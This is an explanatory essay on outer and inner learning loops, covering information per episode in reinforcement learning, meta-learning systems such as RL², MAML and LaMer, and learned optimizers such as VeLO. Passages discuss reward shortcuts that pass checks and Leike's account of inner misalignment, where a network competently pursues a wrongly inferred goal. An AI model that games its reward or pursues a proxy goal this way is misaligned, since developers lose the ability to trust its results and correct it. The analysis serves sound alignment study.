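Biologists have not settled on how to measure this information. The usual method counts the positions in the genome where any change would reduce fitness, and Peck and Waxman (2025) show in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* that it can fail badly. In their model genome of 5 million positions, every position affects how all the others work. Evolution stops after about 17 beneficial mutations, when any single change would do harm. The usual method then gives 10 million bits, two for each position, although almost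 the entire sequence is still the random one the population started with.

The estimates range from a small fraction of a bit per generation to several hundred bits, or 10,000 bits in MacKay's model. All are small compared with the amount of learning the outer loop is supposed to control. For example, 600 bits spread over 10,000 breeding individuals is 0.06 bits per life, and each life contains about a billion brain updates.

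### Information per token

Language models begin with pretraining, in which the model reads an enormous amount of text and predicts each next token (a word or part of a word). The text itself supplies the correct answer every time. If the model gave the correct token a probability of p, seeing that token provides

$$-\log_2 p \ \text{bits}$$

Suppose the text reads "The sky is blue" and the model gave "blue" a probability of 1 in 100,000. The correct answer provides 16.6 bits of information, and gradient descent can strengthen the connections that would have made "blue" more likely.

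A model trained to predict the next token gets feedback at every token. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, estimates how much information this provides over a whole training run. With a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, each token can provide at most about 16 bits. The figure falls to about 11 once a model has learned how common each token is, and it is about 3 for most of training because the context makes the next token fairly predictable. Ord checked this against GPT-4, whose weights can hold about 3 × 10¹³ bits by his figures and which trained on about 10¹³ tokens, again giving 3 bits per token. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by the AI researcher John Schulman and colleagues, gives a lower typical value of around 1 bit per token.

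### Information per episode

Reinforcement learning usually comes after pretraining. The model works on a task, such as a mathematics problem or a piece of programming, and in the simplest version it receives one verdict at the end of the attempt (the episode): pass or fail. How much the verdict can teach depends on how predictable it was. If the model passes with probability p, a pass provides log₂(1/p) bits and a failure log₂(1/(1−p)) bits. Weighting each by how often it happens gives the average

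$$H(p) = p\log_2\frac{1}{p} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$$

A pass/fail result gives a maximum average of exactly 1 bit, at a pass rate of 50 percent. At 1 percent, a pass gives 6.64 bits but happens once in a hundred attempts, so it adds 0.066 bits to the average. Failures add another 0.014, for a total of about 0.08 bits. If the episode is a million tokens long, that is about 0.00000008 bits per token.

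Episodes of that length are realistic. Ord took 10,000 tokens as typical of the first reasoning models and guessed that OpenAI's o3 needed about a million output tokens for tasks that take a person an hour and a half. Even at the ideal pass rate, a verdict on such a task provides only a millionth of a bit per token, so Ord estimated that roughly a millionth as much information is available from a given amount of computation as in pretraining.

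The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out in *bits per sample* that a beginner learns especially little from pass-or-fail verdicts because it rarely passes. An untrained model that guesses one token out of 100,000 learns 16.6 bits from being told the answer, but by the formula above it learns less than 0.0002 bits on average from being told whether its guess was right. Verdicts become as informative as answers only when the model already succeeds about half the time. Patel thinks this helps explain the success of programs that learn by playing against themselves, since an equally matched opponent keeps the pass rate near 50 percent.

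Someone might hope that a larger model could extract more from each verdict, since the verdict leads to a correction for every one of its weights. Thinking Machines proved that this does not help in the standard method, policy gradient. The correction G from one episode is the product of two factors:

$$G = S \times A, \qquad S = \nabla_w \log P_w(\text{episode})$$

S is the direction in which to move the weights w to make the same actions more likely. Computing it requires the model's own actions but no information about whether they succeeded. A is a single number for how much better or worse the episode went than expected. All the information in the correction about what the task rewards must therefore come through A. If A can take B different values, it provides at most log₂ B bits, however large the model is.

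Under these ceilings, even a whole training run supplies little information. In one of Thinking Machines' experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, so it received at most about 320,000 bits. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on 5.3 million episodes, so it received at most 5.3 million bits, which is less than a megabyte.

The ceiling applies to one way of training. Developers can also give partial credit or score the early steps of an attempt separately. However, Ord doubts that a finer score would yield more than a few useful bits, and Patel notes that DeepSeek found intermediate scores hard to make work. Thinking Machines acknowledge that an agent could learn much more from each episode if it also learned to predict what it will observe.

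### What the count of bits leaves out

Reinforcement learning has produced large gains in mathematics and programming despite providing very few bits per token, so bits per token can't be all that matters. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) observes that these gains sometimes appear within ten training steps. The essay accepts the bit counts and suggests an explanation, which it describes as speculative, based on how much of the information is relevant to the task. All of the small amount of information in a verdict is about success, whereas most of the huge amount in pretraining concerns things like the exact wording of a sentence, which have little to do with completing a task.

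Policy gradient also applies the verdict on an episode to every action in it, making them all more likely after a success and less likely after a failure. Gwern illustrates this with a program that learned the video game Pong. If it won 12 games out of 100 and made 200 moves in each, training reinforced all 2,400 moves from the games it won, including the bad ones. Good moves are slightly more common in games the program wins, so over thousands of games training reinforces them more often than it penalizes them.

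Natural selection has no equivalent of this step. Gwern cites a 2017 comparison by Salimans and colleagues, who trained game-playing networks by a method closer to evolution. They ran thousands of slightly different copies of a network and combined them according to their final scores, without tracing the scores back to particular weights. Standard gradient methods needed only a third to a tenth as many games, and their advantage grew on harder problems. Both approaches learned from game scores, so the difference came from what the outer loop could change, which is the third question.

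Pretraining matters even more, because a model that already writes programs and solves equations may need only a small adjustment to do so reliably. A few bits can be enough to choose among things the model can already do, since ten bits can pick one option out of 1,024.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested how small the adjustment can be. They froze a model with more than 7 billion weights and used reinforcement learning to train only 13 added numbers (208 bits in total). The model's score on school mathematics problems rose from 76 to 91 percent. When they trained the same 13 numbers on written solutions instead of verdicts on its answers, the score reached only 83 percent, and that method needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well. Morris and colleagues suggest that a written solution mixes useful steps with irrelevant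 details, and the model has no way to separate them. Over repeated attempts and verdicts, the details that correlate with success add up and the rest cancel out. The model may have seen similar problems in pretraining, which would make the result an even clearer case of selecting an existing ability.

These findings support reinforcement learning as a way to improve performance, but they are less reassuring about control. The 2026 essay's claim that every bit is about success holds only if the reward measures exactly what the developers want, as one of its footnotes acknowledges. A passing verdict doesn't show how the attempt passed. Patel suspects that some models win programming contests yet leave obvious bugs in ordinary code because training cannot distinguish a sound general method from a shortcut that happens to pass. If a few hundred bits are enough to bring out a useful habit, they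 are also enough for a harmful one that passes equally often.

### Three outer loops compared

On the second question alone, evolution and reinforcement learning look similar. The generous estimate for selection was 0.06 bits per life, and a pass-or-fail verdict provides 0.08 bits per episode when 1 percent of episodes pass. The comparison is rough because the two numbers measure somewhat different things and because reinforcement learning, unlike selection, trains the learner directly. Reinforcement learning is closer to evolution when the agent also learns within its working text during a long episode, before the verdict.

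| Question | Human evolution | Next-word pretraining | Reinforcement learning with one verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner steps per outer update | About a billion brain updates per generation | None, since the update is itself the learning step | None that change the weights, but up to a million tokens or more of reasoning and action |
| Information | From a fraction of a bit to several hundred bits per generation for the whole population (10,000 in MacKay's model) | Up to 16 bits per token at first, later about 1 to 3 | At most 1 bit per episode, and 0.08 at a 1 percent pass rate |
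| What the outer loop can change | Genes, which set starting conditions and learning rules | Every weight, with a separate error signal for each token | Every weight, but with one verdict for all the tokens in an episode |
| Observation and intervention during a run | None | Developers can track the errors and stop or change the run at any time | Developers can read or stop an episode, but the verdict comes only at the end |
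| What happens to the learning | Death erases it, except for what culture passes on | It stays in the weights | Changes to the weights stay, while the working text normally disappears |

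## Networks trained to learn new tasks

In meta-learning, the outer loop trains a network on many tasks and scores it after some practice at each one. RL² (2016) stores the results of that practice in the network's memory, while MAML (2017) stores them in its weights.

### RL²: learning in memory

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) set out to train a reinforcement learning algorithm instead of writing one. They used a recurrent network, which carries internal numbers (its hidden state) from each step to the next. At every step, the network received its current situation, its previous action, the reward for that action and a signal for whether the attempt had ended. The researchers kept the hidden state between attempts at the same task and reset it before each new task.

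One of their tests was the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines that pay out with different, unknown probabilities. One outer update went as follows:

1. Draw a set of new bandit problems, each with random payout probabilities.
2. Let the network play each problem for a fixed number of pulls, such as 500. Its weights stay fixed, and only the hidden state changes.
3. Add up the rewards from all the pulls in each problem.
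4. Adjust the weights so that choices that led to high totals become more likely.

Each update used 250,000 pulls, or 500 separate problems of 500 pulls each. The network learned to try unfamiliar machines early, without being programmed to explore, because the outer loop counted the reward from every pull. Finding a good machine early gains more reward over the remaining pulls than the search loses.

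With five machines and ten pulls, the trained network collected 6.7 payouts on average. Random play collected 5.0, and the Gittins index, a method mathematicians designed for such problems, collected 6.6. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, the network collected 438.9, well above random play (249.6) but below the Gittins index (463.7). To find the cause of this gap, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins index, and it then did as well as the index. So the network could implement a better learning algorithm than the one the outer loop had found.

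They also tested the design in small mazes with a hidden target, allowing two attempts at each maze. Successful attempts took an average of 52 steps the first time and 39 the second. Occasionally the network found the target but did not retain its location and had to search for it again.

*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that RL² still has an inner and an outer stage in theory, although a single network handles both. This makes F hard to locate. The researchers wrote down C, the total reward, and supplied rewards to the network as information, but never specified an objective for the learning in the hidden state. If there is an inner objective, it is implicit in the weights.

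### MAML: learning in the weights

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, used ordinary gradient descent as the inner learner. Their method, MAML, trains only the weights from which the inner learner starts. One outer update has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of tasks. In one test there were four, and each required the network to tell five kinds of object apart after seeing one labelled photograph of each.
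2. For each task, copy the starting weights and take a few gradient steps on the practice examples.
3. Measure the error of each adapted copy on new examples from the same task.
4. Change the starting weights in the direction that would have reduced those errors, and discard the copies.

With a single inner step, the adapted weights for task i are

$$w_i' = w_0 - \alpha\,\nabla L_i(w_0)$$

and the outer update is

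$$w_0 \leftarrow w_0 - \beta\,\nabla_{w_0} \sum_i L_i(w_i')$$

where L_i is the loss on task i, and α and β set the sizes of the inner and outer steps. The outer update differentiates through the inner one, so it takes account of how each starting weight affected the result of learning. Natural selection has no way to do this.

A network with a single weight w shows how MAML differs from ordinary training. Task A has the loss w², which is lowest at w = 0, and task B has the loss 2(w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1. With a step size of α = 1/4, one inner step halves w on task A and moves it to exactly 1 on task B, wherever it started. Ordinary training on both tasks together would settle on w = 2/3. MAML settles on w = 0, the best weight for task A, because one step solves task B from any starting point. The total loss at w = 0 is higher than at w = 2/3 before the inner step (2 instead of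 2/3) but lower after it (0 instead of 1/9).

Finn and colleagues trained a simulated cheetah to run either forwards or backwards, with only the reward to indicate which direction. Its average score was −51 before any practice, 293 after one gradient step and 316 after three.

In MAML, F is almost a copy of C because the inner and outer loops use the same kind of error, measured on different examples from the same task. This is easy to arrange when the outer criterion, unlike reproductive fitness, is an error that can be measured immediately.

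### Larger worlds and language models

DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team applied the memory design on a much larger scale in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). Their Adaptive Agent, or AdA, trained for 100 billion steps in a simulated 3D world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Many tasks had hidden rules about what happened when certain objects touched, so the agent had to experiment. Each attempt lasted 10 to 40 seconds, and during training the agent kept its memory for up to six attempts at a task.

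Given up to 13 attempts, AdA did better than on its first attempt in over 80 percent of the unseen tasks. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players, although the players reported lag that may have lowered their scores. The limits of AdA's learning reflected its training. Some people solved a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, but AdA failed it. Such situations were extremely rare in its training world.

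Language models suit the memory design because they already learn in context. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained a model with 4 billion weights to use up to three attempts at a task. After each failure the model wrote a reflection on what had gone wrong, and this text went into its input for the next attempt. The outer loop gave each action credit for later attempts as well as the current one, at a discount of 0.6 per attempt. It also trained the reflections themselves, using the reward from the attempt that followed. The researchers called the method LaMer and compared it with the strongest of four ordinary reinforcement learning methods on Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), Minesweeper and WebShop (a simulated online shop):

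| Task | Ordinary training, first attempt | Ordinary training, within three attempts | LaMer, first attempt | LaMer, within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 44.1% | 42.4% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | 52.0% | 55.1% | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| WebShop | 73.4% | 75.2% | 67.8% | 89.1% |

In Minesweeper and WebShop, LaMer did worse than ordinary training on the first attempt. Its outer loop had led it to use part of that attempt to gather information, much as the reward search of Singh and colleagues produced agents that opened empty boxes. The three-attempt figures count a success on any attempt, so merely varying the attempts would raise those figures somewhat. But the written reflections also mattered, since the success rate in Sokoban was 34.8 percent instead of 55.9 when the model kept only a record of its earlier attempts.

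LaMer also did better than ordinary reinforcement learning on kinds of household tasks it had not trained on. For example, it succeeded in 81 percent of tasks that required cooling an object, compared with 58 percent for ordinary reinforcement learning. Both methods used the same number of attempts per update, but LaMer took about twice as long to train because it could not run successive attempts at a task in parallel.

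Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, made the last attempt the target. If attempt n earns a score of R(n), the outer loop rewards its improvement on the attempt before, with R(0) = 0. Over N attempts these improvements add up to

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[R(n) - R(n-1)\right] = R(N)$$

so, apart from the effect of a discount, success in the early attempts is worth nothing in itself. The model's success rate in WebShop rose from 66.4 percent on the first attempt to 100 percent within five, and in Sokoban it rose from 40.6 to 77.3 percent with repeated attempts. This measure also counts a success in any attempt so far. The best conventionally trained model reached 79.7 percent in WebShop and 71.9 percent in Sokoban, so the advantage in Sokoban was only about five points.

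Yang and colleagues also trained the model on games against a varied pool of opponents without telling it which one it faced, so it had to work out each opponent's habits from earlier games and exploit them. It won 67 percent of its tic-tac-toe games against a search program, compared with 60 percent for LaMer and 41 percent for ordinary reinforcement learning.

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) also applies the memory design, to agents that search for information, and *METTA* (2026) applies it to simulated robots. METTA's success rate was up to about 40 percentage points higher than that of other methods on families of robot tasks that were absent from training.

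Two more systems apply MAML's design to language models. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) describes a model that keeps taking gradient steps as it reads a long text, starting from weights that an outer loop trained for this purpose. Both loops use next-token prediction error as their loss, so F matches C. In *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026), F and C differ. The inner loop uses gradient steps to train the model to predict a set of reasoning attempts, and the outer loop scores the adapted model on the task. The inner loss favours reproducing the reasoning whether or not it is sound. The outer loop can only adjust the starting weights so that this training usually helps.

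Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Trajectory-Aided LLM Reasoning*, argue that the usual training of reasoning models is already a form of meta-learning. In their account, each question is a task, the written reasoning is the inner loop, and the loss on the answer belongs to the outer loop. They prove that reading one more token of reasoning has the same effect on the output as some change to the weights. In examples from a mathematics competition, the model they studied became more confident of the answer as its reasoning went on. The proof is a useful way to describe the process, but it does not show whether the reasoning follows an inner objective of its own.

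### Whether a large inner loop pays

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope predicted that developers would not give an inner loop several orders of magnitude more resources than the outer one, because doing so is inefficient. He cited MAML, a well-known method that by his count uses 10 to 40 times more computation in its inner loop than in its outer loop.

His count roughly matches the number of inner steps per outer update that Finn and colleagues report. On photographs, each outer update covered either four tasks or two, with five steps on each, for a total of 20 or 10. The highest total was 80, in a test with handwritten characters. But these steps were spread over many copies of the network, and no copy took more than five during training. The outer loop also had to score every copy and trace the result back through its steps, so the two loops differed less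 in computation than in number of steps. For a comparison with evolution, the number of steps a single learner takes matters more, and a brain takes about a billion.

In the later study he cited, *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (2019), Raghu, Raghu and colleagues removed most of that loop. They asked whether MAML's few inner steps taught the network much, or whether its starting weights already contained features that suited new tasks. They trained a network with MAML, then let only its last layer adapt. With one labelled photograph per category, accuracy fell from 46.9 to 46.3 percent, and with five it fell from 63.1 to 61.0 percent. The earlier layers hardly changed during adaptation even when they were free to. They then trained a version called ANIL, for "almost no inner loop", in which only the last layer adapted from the start of training. It scored 46.7 percent with one photograph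 per category and 61.5 percent with five.

Raghu and colleagues could also discard the last layer after training and classify each new photograph by comparing its features with those of the labelled ones. This worked at least as well as ANIL, scoring 48.0 and 62.2 percent. Pope describes this as getting rid of the inner loop entirely, but the network had used an inner loop during training. When Raghu's team removed it from training too, accuracy with one example fell to 38.3 percent. The speedup from ANIL was also modest, at 1.7 times per training update. If the inner loop had taken ten times as much computation as the rest, removing nearly all of it would have made updates several times faster than that.

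Raghu and colleagues suggest that their finding extends to networks that adapt without changing their weights. One such system reached 44.2 percent accuracy when it processed the labelled examples together and 41.2 percent when it processed each one separately. That evidence also comes from sorting photographs, where a network that has learned good visual features needs to learn very little about a new task. Even with images, the finding weakens when new tasks differ more from the training tasks. *Meta-ticket* (2022) reports that in such cases a method called BOIL, which adapts the earlier layers instead of the last one, does better than both MAML and ANIL.

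Features learned beforehand clearly cannot fully explain how well many memory-based systems perform. Each bandit problem has new payout probabilities, so nothing learned beforehand can reveal which machine is best. A player who cannot remember earlier pulls will do no better than chance on average, while RL² collected up to 76 percent more reward than random play. An agent also needs practice to discover the hidden rules in AdA's tasks and the layout of LaMer's unexplored Minesweeper boards. Inner learning helps when a task depends on facts that the outer loop could not have put into the weights.

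Pope is still right that the imbalance in these systems is small. AdA's memory covered at most six attempts of 300 steps in training, and LaMer's covered three attempts. Longer inner loops also cause technical problems. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* reports that its many inner steps can make training unstable and are slow because they cannot run in parallel.

Researchers may have to accept a weaker outer loop when lifetimes are too long to trace a score back through every step. In *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning*, Miconi (2023) gave small simulated networks lifetimes of 20,000 steps, during which rewards changed their connections 400 times. He considered tracing gradients through so many steps infeasible, so he used an evolutionary method. In each generation, he tried 500 altered copies of a network's inherited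 settings and gave each a single score, its average error late in life.

Each outer update followed 200,000 changes to connections, 400 in each copy. The evolved networks learned to judge whether two signals matched, a task Miconi had excluded from their evolution. The experiment shows that making so many inner changes per outer update can work. But the networks had only 70 neurons and handled very simple signals, so it does not show that this would be an efficient way to build a capable AI system.

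### A reward the network has to work out

RL² and AdA receive rewards while in use, and LaMer receives feedback on whether each attempt succeeded. In *What is inner alignment?*, alignment researcher Jan Leike considers what happens without such signals. He starts from the design of RL² but removes the reward from the network's observations. During training, the developers still calculate the reward and use it for the outer update at the end of a series of attempts, but there is no reward when the network is in use.

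To improve from one attempt to the next, the network now has to judge from its observations how well it is doing. Leike argues that it can succeed only by forming its own representation of the reward, which people will usually find hard to locate or inspect. He defines inner misalignment as a mismatch between the represented reward and the desired reward on the tasks the network encounters in deployment. The representation corresponds to F, although nobody wrote it down, and the desired reward corresponds to C.

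One of his illustrations is a network that chooses between options whose features it can see but whose value it cannot. Suppose there are two features, x₁ and x₂, and the true reward equals x₁. If the features are always equal in training, the network can estimate the reward as

$$\hat r = 0.5\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2$$

and never make a mistake. Gradient descent has no reason to prefer x₁, because equal features produce equal corrections to both weights. Weights that start out equal will therefore both finish at 0.5.

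In use, the features come apart, and the network has to choose between two options:

| Option | x₁ | x₂ | Estimated reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The network chooses A over B, even though A is worth only a fifth as much. A different solution might have avoided this mistake. If the network gives x₁ a weight of a and x₂ a weight of 1 − a, its estimates are perfect in training whatever the value of a, but it chooses correctly here only if a is greater than 2/3. More practice after training would only help the network find more options with a high x₂.

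Leike's best experimental example is a set of maze games from 2021 by Koch, Langosco and colleagues. In training, the agents earned a reward for reaching a gem, which was always yellow. In testing, they had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem, and consistently chose the star. Leike concedes that it is in a way unreasonable to expect an agent to know whether colour or shape matters. He is concerned that the agents still navigated the maze competently, but to the wrong object. The ambiguity between colour and shape does not require an inner learner, as with the agent that always found its reward beside a door.

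An inner learner's misunderstanding of its goal can also guide what it learns next. Leike imagines a language model trained to play unfamiliar board games from written rules. The model has to work out what counts as winning before it can plan its moves. If people then describe a new game in an unfamiliar way, the model may infer the wrong goal and still plan well for it. The experiments with LaMer and MAGE do not test for this, because their tasks have clear conditions for success and the models find out whether they succeeded.

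### Retraining with a trusted reward

Leike thinks fairly simple techniques can deal with this kind of misalignment. If developers have a reward they trust on the new tasks, they can train the network on those tasks to correct its representation. Natural selection had no direct access to what a living person had learned, but developers can further train the weights that contain a meta-learning system's representation.

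For the remedy to work, developers must be able to evaluate the network's behaviour reliably, notice when the tasks have changed, and keep the network away from dangerous situations until they have retrained it. Leike says they also need to do these things for other parts of alignment.

The two-feature example shows why the last requirement can be difficult to meet. Suppose the developers retrain the network only on option B until its estimate is correct. Because x₂ is zero in that option, only the weight on x₁ changes, rising from 0.5 to 1. The network then values both options at 1 and still has no reason to avoid A. To correct the weight on x₂, the developers also need the true value of A or of another option in which x₂ is not zero. If they can learn that value only by letting the network choose A, they have to allow the mistake they wanted to prevent.

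Timing matters too, particularly if the reward comes from a model of human judgements, which also needs updating when the tasks change. Leike points out that a network can cause such changes itself. His board-game-playing network might use toxic language and drive some people away. The remaining players would prefer other kinds of game, and the network would be more likely to misunderstand their goals. If this happens faster than the developers can update their model of human judgements, retraining will fit the network to an outdated reward.

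## Learned optimizers and learned update rules

In MAML, the outer loop chooses the starting weights, which ordinary gradient descent then updates. With a learned optimizer, the outer loop shapes the update rule itself, and the network being trained can start from random weights.

### Replacing a hand-written rule

Most developers train networks with a rule that people wrote, such as Adam. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and another, v, of their squares. Apart from some small corrections, its update is

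$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}$$

People chose this formula, and they still have to choose the step size η for each new problem.

Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, put a small recurrent network in the formula's place. At each step it received the gradient for one weight, together with its own memory s of earlier steps, and its output was the change to that weight:

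$$w_{t+1} = w_t + g_\phi\big(\nabla L(w_t),\, s_t\big)$$

Here φ stands for the numbers inside the small network, which are all that the outer loop adjusts. The same small network, with two layers of 20 units, handled every weight separately, so it could train networks of different sizes. One round of the outer loop had three parts:

1. Start a network from random weights and let the optimizer train it for 100 steps.
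2. Add up the network's loss over all the steps.
3. Work out how that total would change with each number in φ, and adjust φ to reduce it.

The learned optimizer reduced the loss on handwritten digits faster than Adam and three other hand-designed rules, each with a tuned step size. It also worked on networks with twice as many units or an extra layer. It failed on networks with a different activation function, which changed how training unfolded.

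### Why long runs are hard to control

Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step left, so a change to the rule affects the final result through every later step. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, worked this out for a rule with only one adjustable number, the step size η. For a network with a single weight, let gᵢ be the slope of the loss at step i and κⱼ its curvature at step j. The effect of η on the loss after T steps is then

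$$\frac{dL(w_T)}{d\eta} = -\,g_T \sum_{i=0}^{T-1} g_i \prod_{j=i+1}^{T-1} \left(1 - \eta\,\kappa_j\right)$$

The product has one factor for every step between step i and the end of the run. Where the loss curves downwards, κ is negative and the factor is greater than 1. With η = 0.1 and κ = −0.1, for example, the factor is 1.01. If it stays at 1.01, the effect of an early step grows about 2.7 times over 100 steps and about 10⁴³ times over 10,000. If the factor were 0.99, the effect would shrink to about 10⁻⁴⁴ of its original size over 10,000 steps, and the outer loop would learn nothing about how the run began. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (2021) finds the same exponential growth or decay in other systems that repeat a step many times.

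An enormous gradient can be correct but useless, because it describes only the effect of an infinitesimal change. Metz and colleagues trained a small network with Adam for 40 steps, using step sizes between 0.1469 and 0.1484 and keeping all the randomness fixed. The runs began alike but produced very different networks, although their step sizes differed by only about 1 percent.

One remedy is to cut each run into short windows and calculate a separate gradient for each, as Andrychowicz and colleagues did with windows of 20 steps. This saves computation and limits gradient explosion, but it ignores a change's effects after its window ends. Metz and colleagues started Adam at a step size of 0.001, close to the best value for their network, and let an outer loop tune it over runs of 10,000 steps. With short windows, the outer loop reduced the step size and made the results worse. The sum of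 the windows' gradients tended to point opposite to the true gradient.

Leaving steps out can sometimes help. Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs (2026), in *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling*, study runs in which the derivative eventually settles on the right value but may first move away from it. In such runs, dropping the early steps from the calculation reduces the error and saves memory. This method keeps the end of the run, which a short training run never reaches.

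### Short-horizon bias

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) explain in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* why outer loops that score short runs choose step sizes that are too small. Suppose the loss is steep in one direction, with a curvature of 1, and shallow in another, with a curvature of 0.01. Noise in the data keeps the weights jittering. At a step size of 0.5, 1,000 steps remove over 99 percent of the initial error in the shallow direction, while at 0.01 they remove less than 10 percent. But the smaller step size also reduces the variance of the jitter in the steep direction by a factor of about 66, and much of that reduction appears within a few dozen steps. A score taken after a few dozen steps therefore reflects mainly the reduced jitter and little of the slower progress in the shallow direction.

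Wu and colleagues compared two step-size schedules on a noisy test problem with 1,000 such directions. The schedule chosen to minimize the loss after 250 steps reached a final loss of 4.25, while the one that always minimized the loss at the next step reached 63.86. Without noise, the two schedules did equally well. The bias also disappears if the loss is equally steep and equally noisy in every direction, but neural network training rarely comes close to either condition.

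They also warn against relying on an outer loop that optimizes its score badly. Some of their early runs got stuck on settings that happened to work well, and a more effective outer loop would have moved to worse ones. A better search therefore doesn't help if the outer loop scores runs of the wrong length. Similarly, in Sorg's Fish-or-Bait experiment, the best reward for a short life taught the agent an aversion to fish that hurt it in a longer one.

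### Estimating the gradient by trial

The outer loop can avoid the long product altogether by trying slightly altered rules and comparing the results. It draws P random changes ε to φ, runs the inner learner with each change added and then subtracted, and combines the resulting losses J:

$$\hat{G} = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2 P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} \varepsilon_i\left[\,J(\phi+\varepsilon_i) - J(\phi-\varepsilon_i)\,\right]$$

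where σ sets the size of the changes. The estimate cannot explode, because it never follows the effect of a change through the individual steps. Averaging over nearby rules also smooths out the abrupt jumps that made the exact gradient useless. But each pair of runs yields only one number, the difference between two losses, and this has to guide every parameter in φ. Natural selection has a similar limitation.

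Metz and colleagues calculated the gradient both ways and gave more weight to whichever estimate was less noisy at the time. The estimate from backpropagating through the training steps had a variance about five orders of magnitude lower than the other's early in outer training, but about twenty orders of magnitude higher by the end. They used this mixture to train an optimizer of about 1,000 parameters on runs of 10,000 steps, and it trained small image-recognition networks faster than tuned hand-written rules did.

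A later variant, persistent evolution strategies, updates φ after each short window but keeps a record of the changes it tried in earlier windows. This lets it penalize an early change for damage that appears later in the run. The method removes the bias caused by short windows, although its gradient estimates remain noisy.

### VeLO

In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) tested how well a learned optimizer could perform when trained with far more computation. For each block of weights, a network of 512 units receives statistics about the weights and gradients, the current loss, and the fraction of the training run completed. It outputs the weights of a tiny second network, which calculates the change to each weight in the block. The outer loop trained VeLO by the method of random changes, scoring it only on the training loss at the end of a full run.

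Training VeLO took about 4,000 TPU-months, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's AI chips for a month. Without any tuning, VeLO trained models faster than Adam with a tuned step size on all 83 test tasks, and more than four times as fast on about half of them.

The outer loop scored VeLO only on the loss at the end of a run, so VeLO sometimes lets the loss level off or even rise for a while, then reduces it sharply just before the end. This requires users to enter the total number of steps in advance, which *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), an outside evaluation, lists as a caveat. If they continue past that number, the loss tends to drift upwards. Restarting VeLO on the partly trained network usually makes the loss jump and only partly recover, because every network in VeLO's own training started from random weights.

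VeLO also did worse than tuned hand-written rules on models with more than about 500 million weights. On a language model with 100 million weights, many runs broke down because the signals inside the network kept growing. The researchers think this happened because the task was much larger than those used in the outer loop. They fixed it by adding a hand-written term that pulls the weights towards zero.

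For a single learner, VeLO's outer loop was much weaker than MAML's. In most of VeLO's training, a network took up to 20,000 steps before the outer loop scored it, and in a later phase up to 200,000, compared with five in MAML. Each outer update also drew on at least 10,000 runs, which would total 200 million inner steps at 20,000 steps each. Pope predicted that developers would avoid imbalances of several orders of magnitude because they are inefficient. VeLO is an exception, though the amount of compute its training took supports his reason.

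### Cheaper optimizers in 2026

In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) trained an optimizer in 4.5 hours on one graphics processor. They used four simple tasks with 8-by-8-pixel images and updated the rule every 50 steps using persistent evolution strategies. When used to train a language model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times larger than the networks it was trained on, the optimizer did better than both VeLO and AdamW, the commonly used version of Adam. On a model with 124 million weights, the better of two versions of Celo2 practically tied with Muon, a newer hand-written rule, finishing at a loss of 3.3559 compared with Muon's 3.3564.

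Part of the improvement came from learning less of the update rule. Celo2's small network determines the direction of each update, but a separate calculation fixes the size of its output, and people set the step size and its schedule. An earlier version also learned the schedule and failed on large tasks. This fits the finding by Wu and colleagues that an outer loop gets the step size wrong when it scores short runs.

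| What the outer loop trained | Longest run in training | Length of test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2016 optimizer | 100 steps | 200 steps | Still ahead of hand-written rules |
| A step-size schedule tested by Wu and colleagues | 100 steps | 20,000 steps | Loss over 1,000 times higher than with a schedule chosen for 20,000 steps |
| VeLO | 200,000 steps | 200,000 steps or more | On one task, worse than a tuned hand-written rule and worse than its own shorter runs |
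| Celo2 | 2,000 steps | 50,000 steps | Stable, and ahead of AdamW and VeLO |

*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) changes where the practice runs begin. Outer loops normally start every run from random weights, so much of the training goes to early steps that the optimizer already handles well. Failures come later in a run, as errors build up. The paper's method, ELO, saves the network at its lowest loss, just before progress stops or reverses, and starts 80 percent of later runs from such a saved point.

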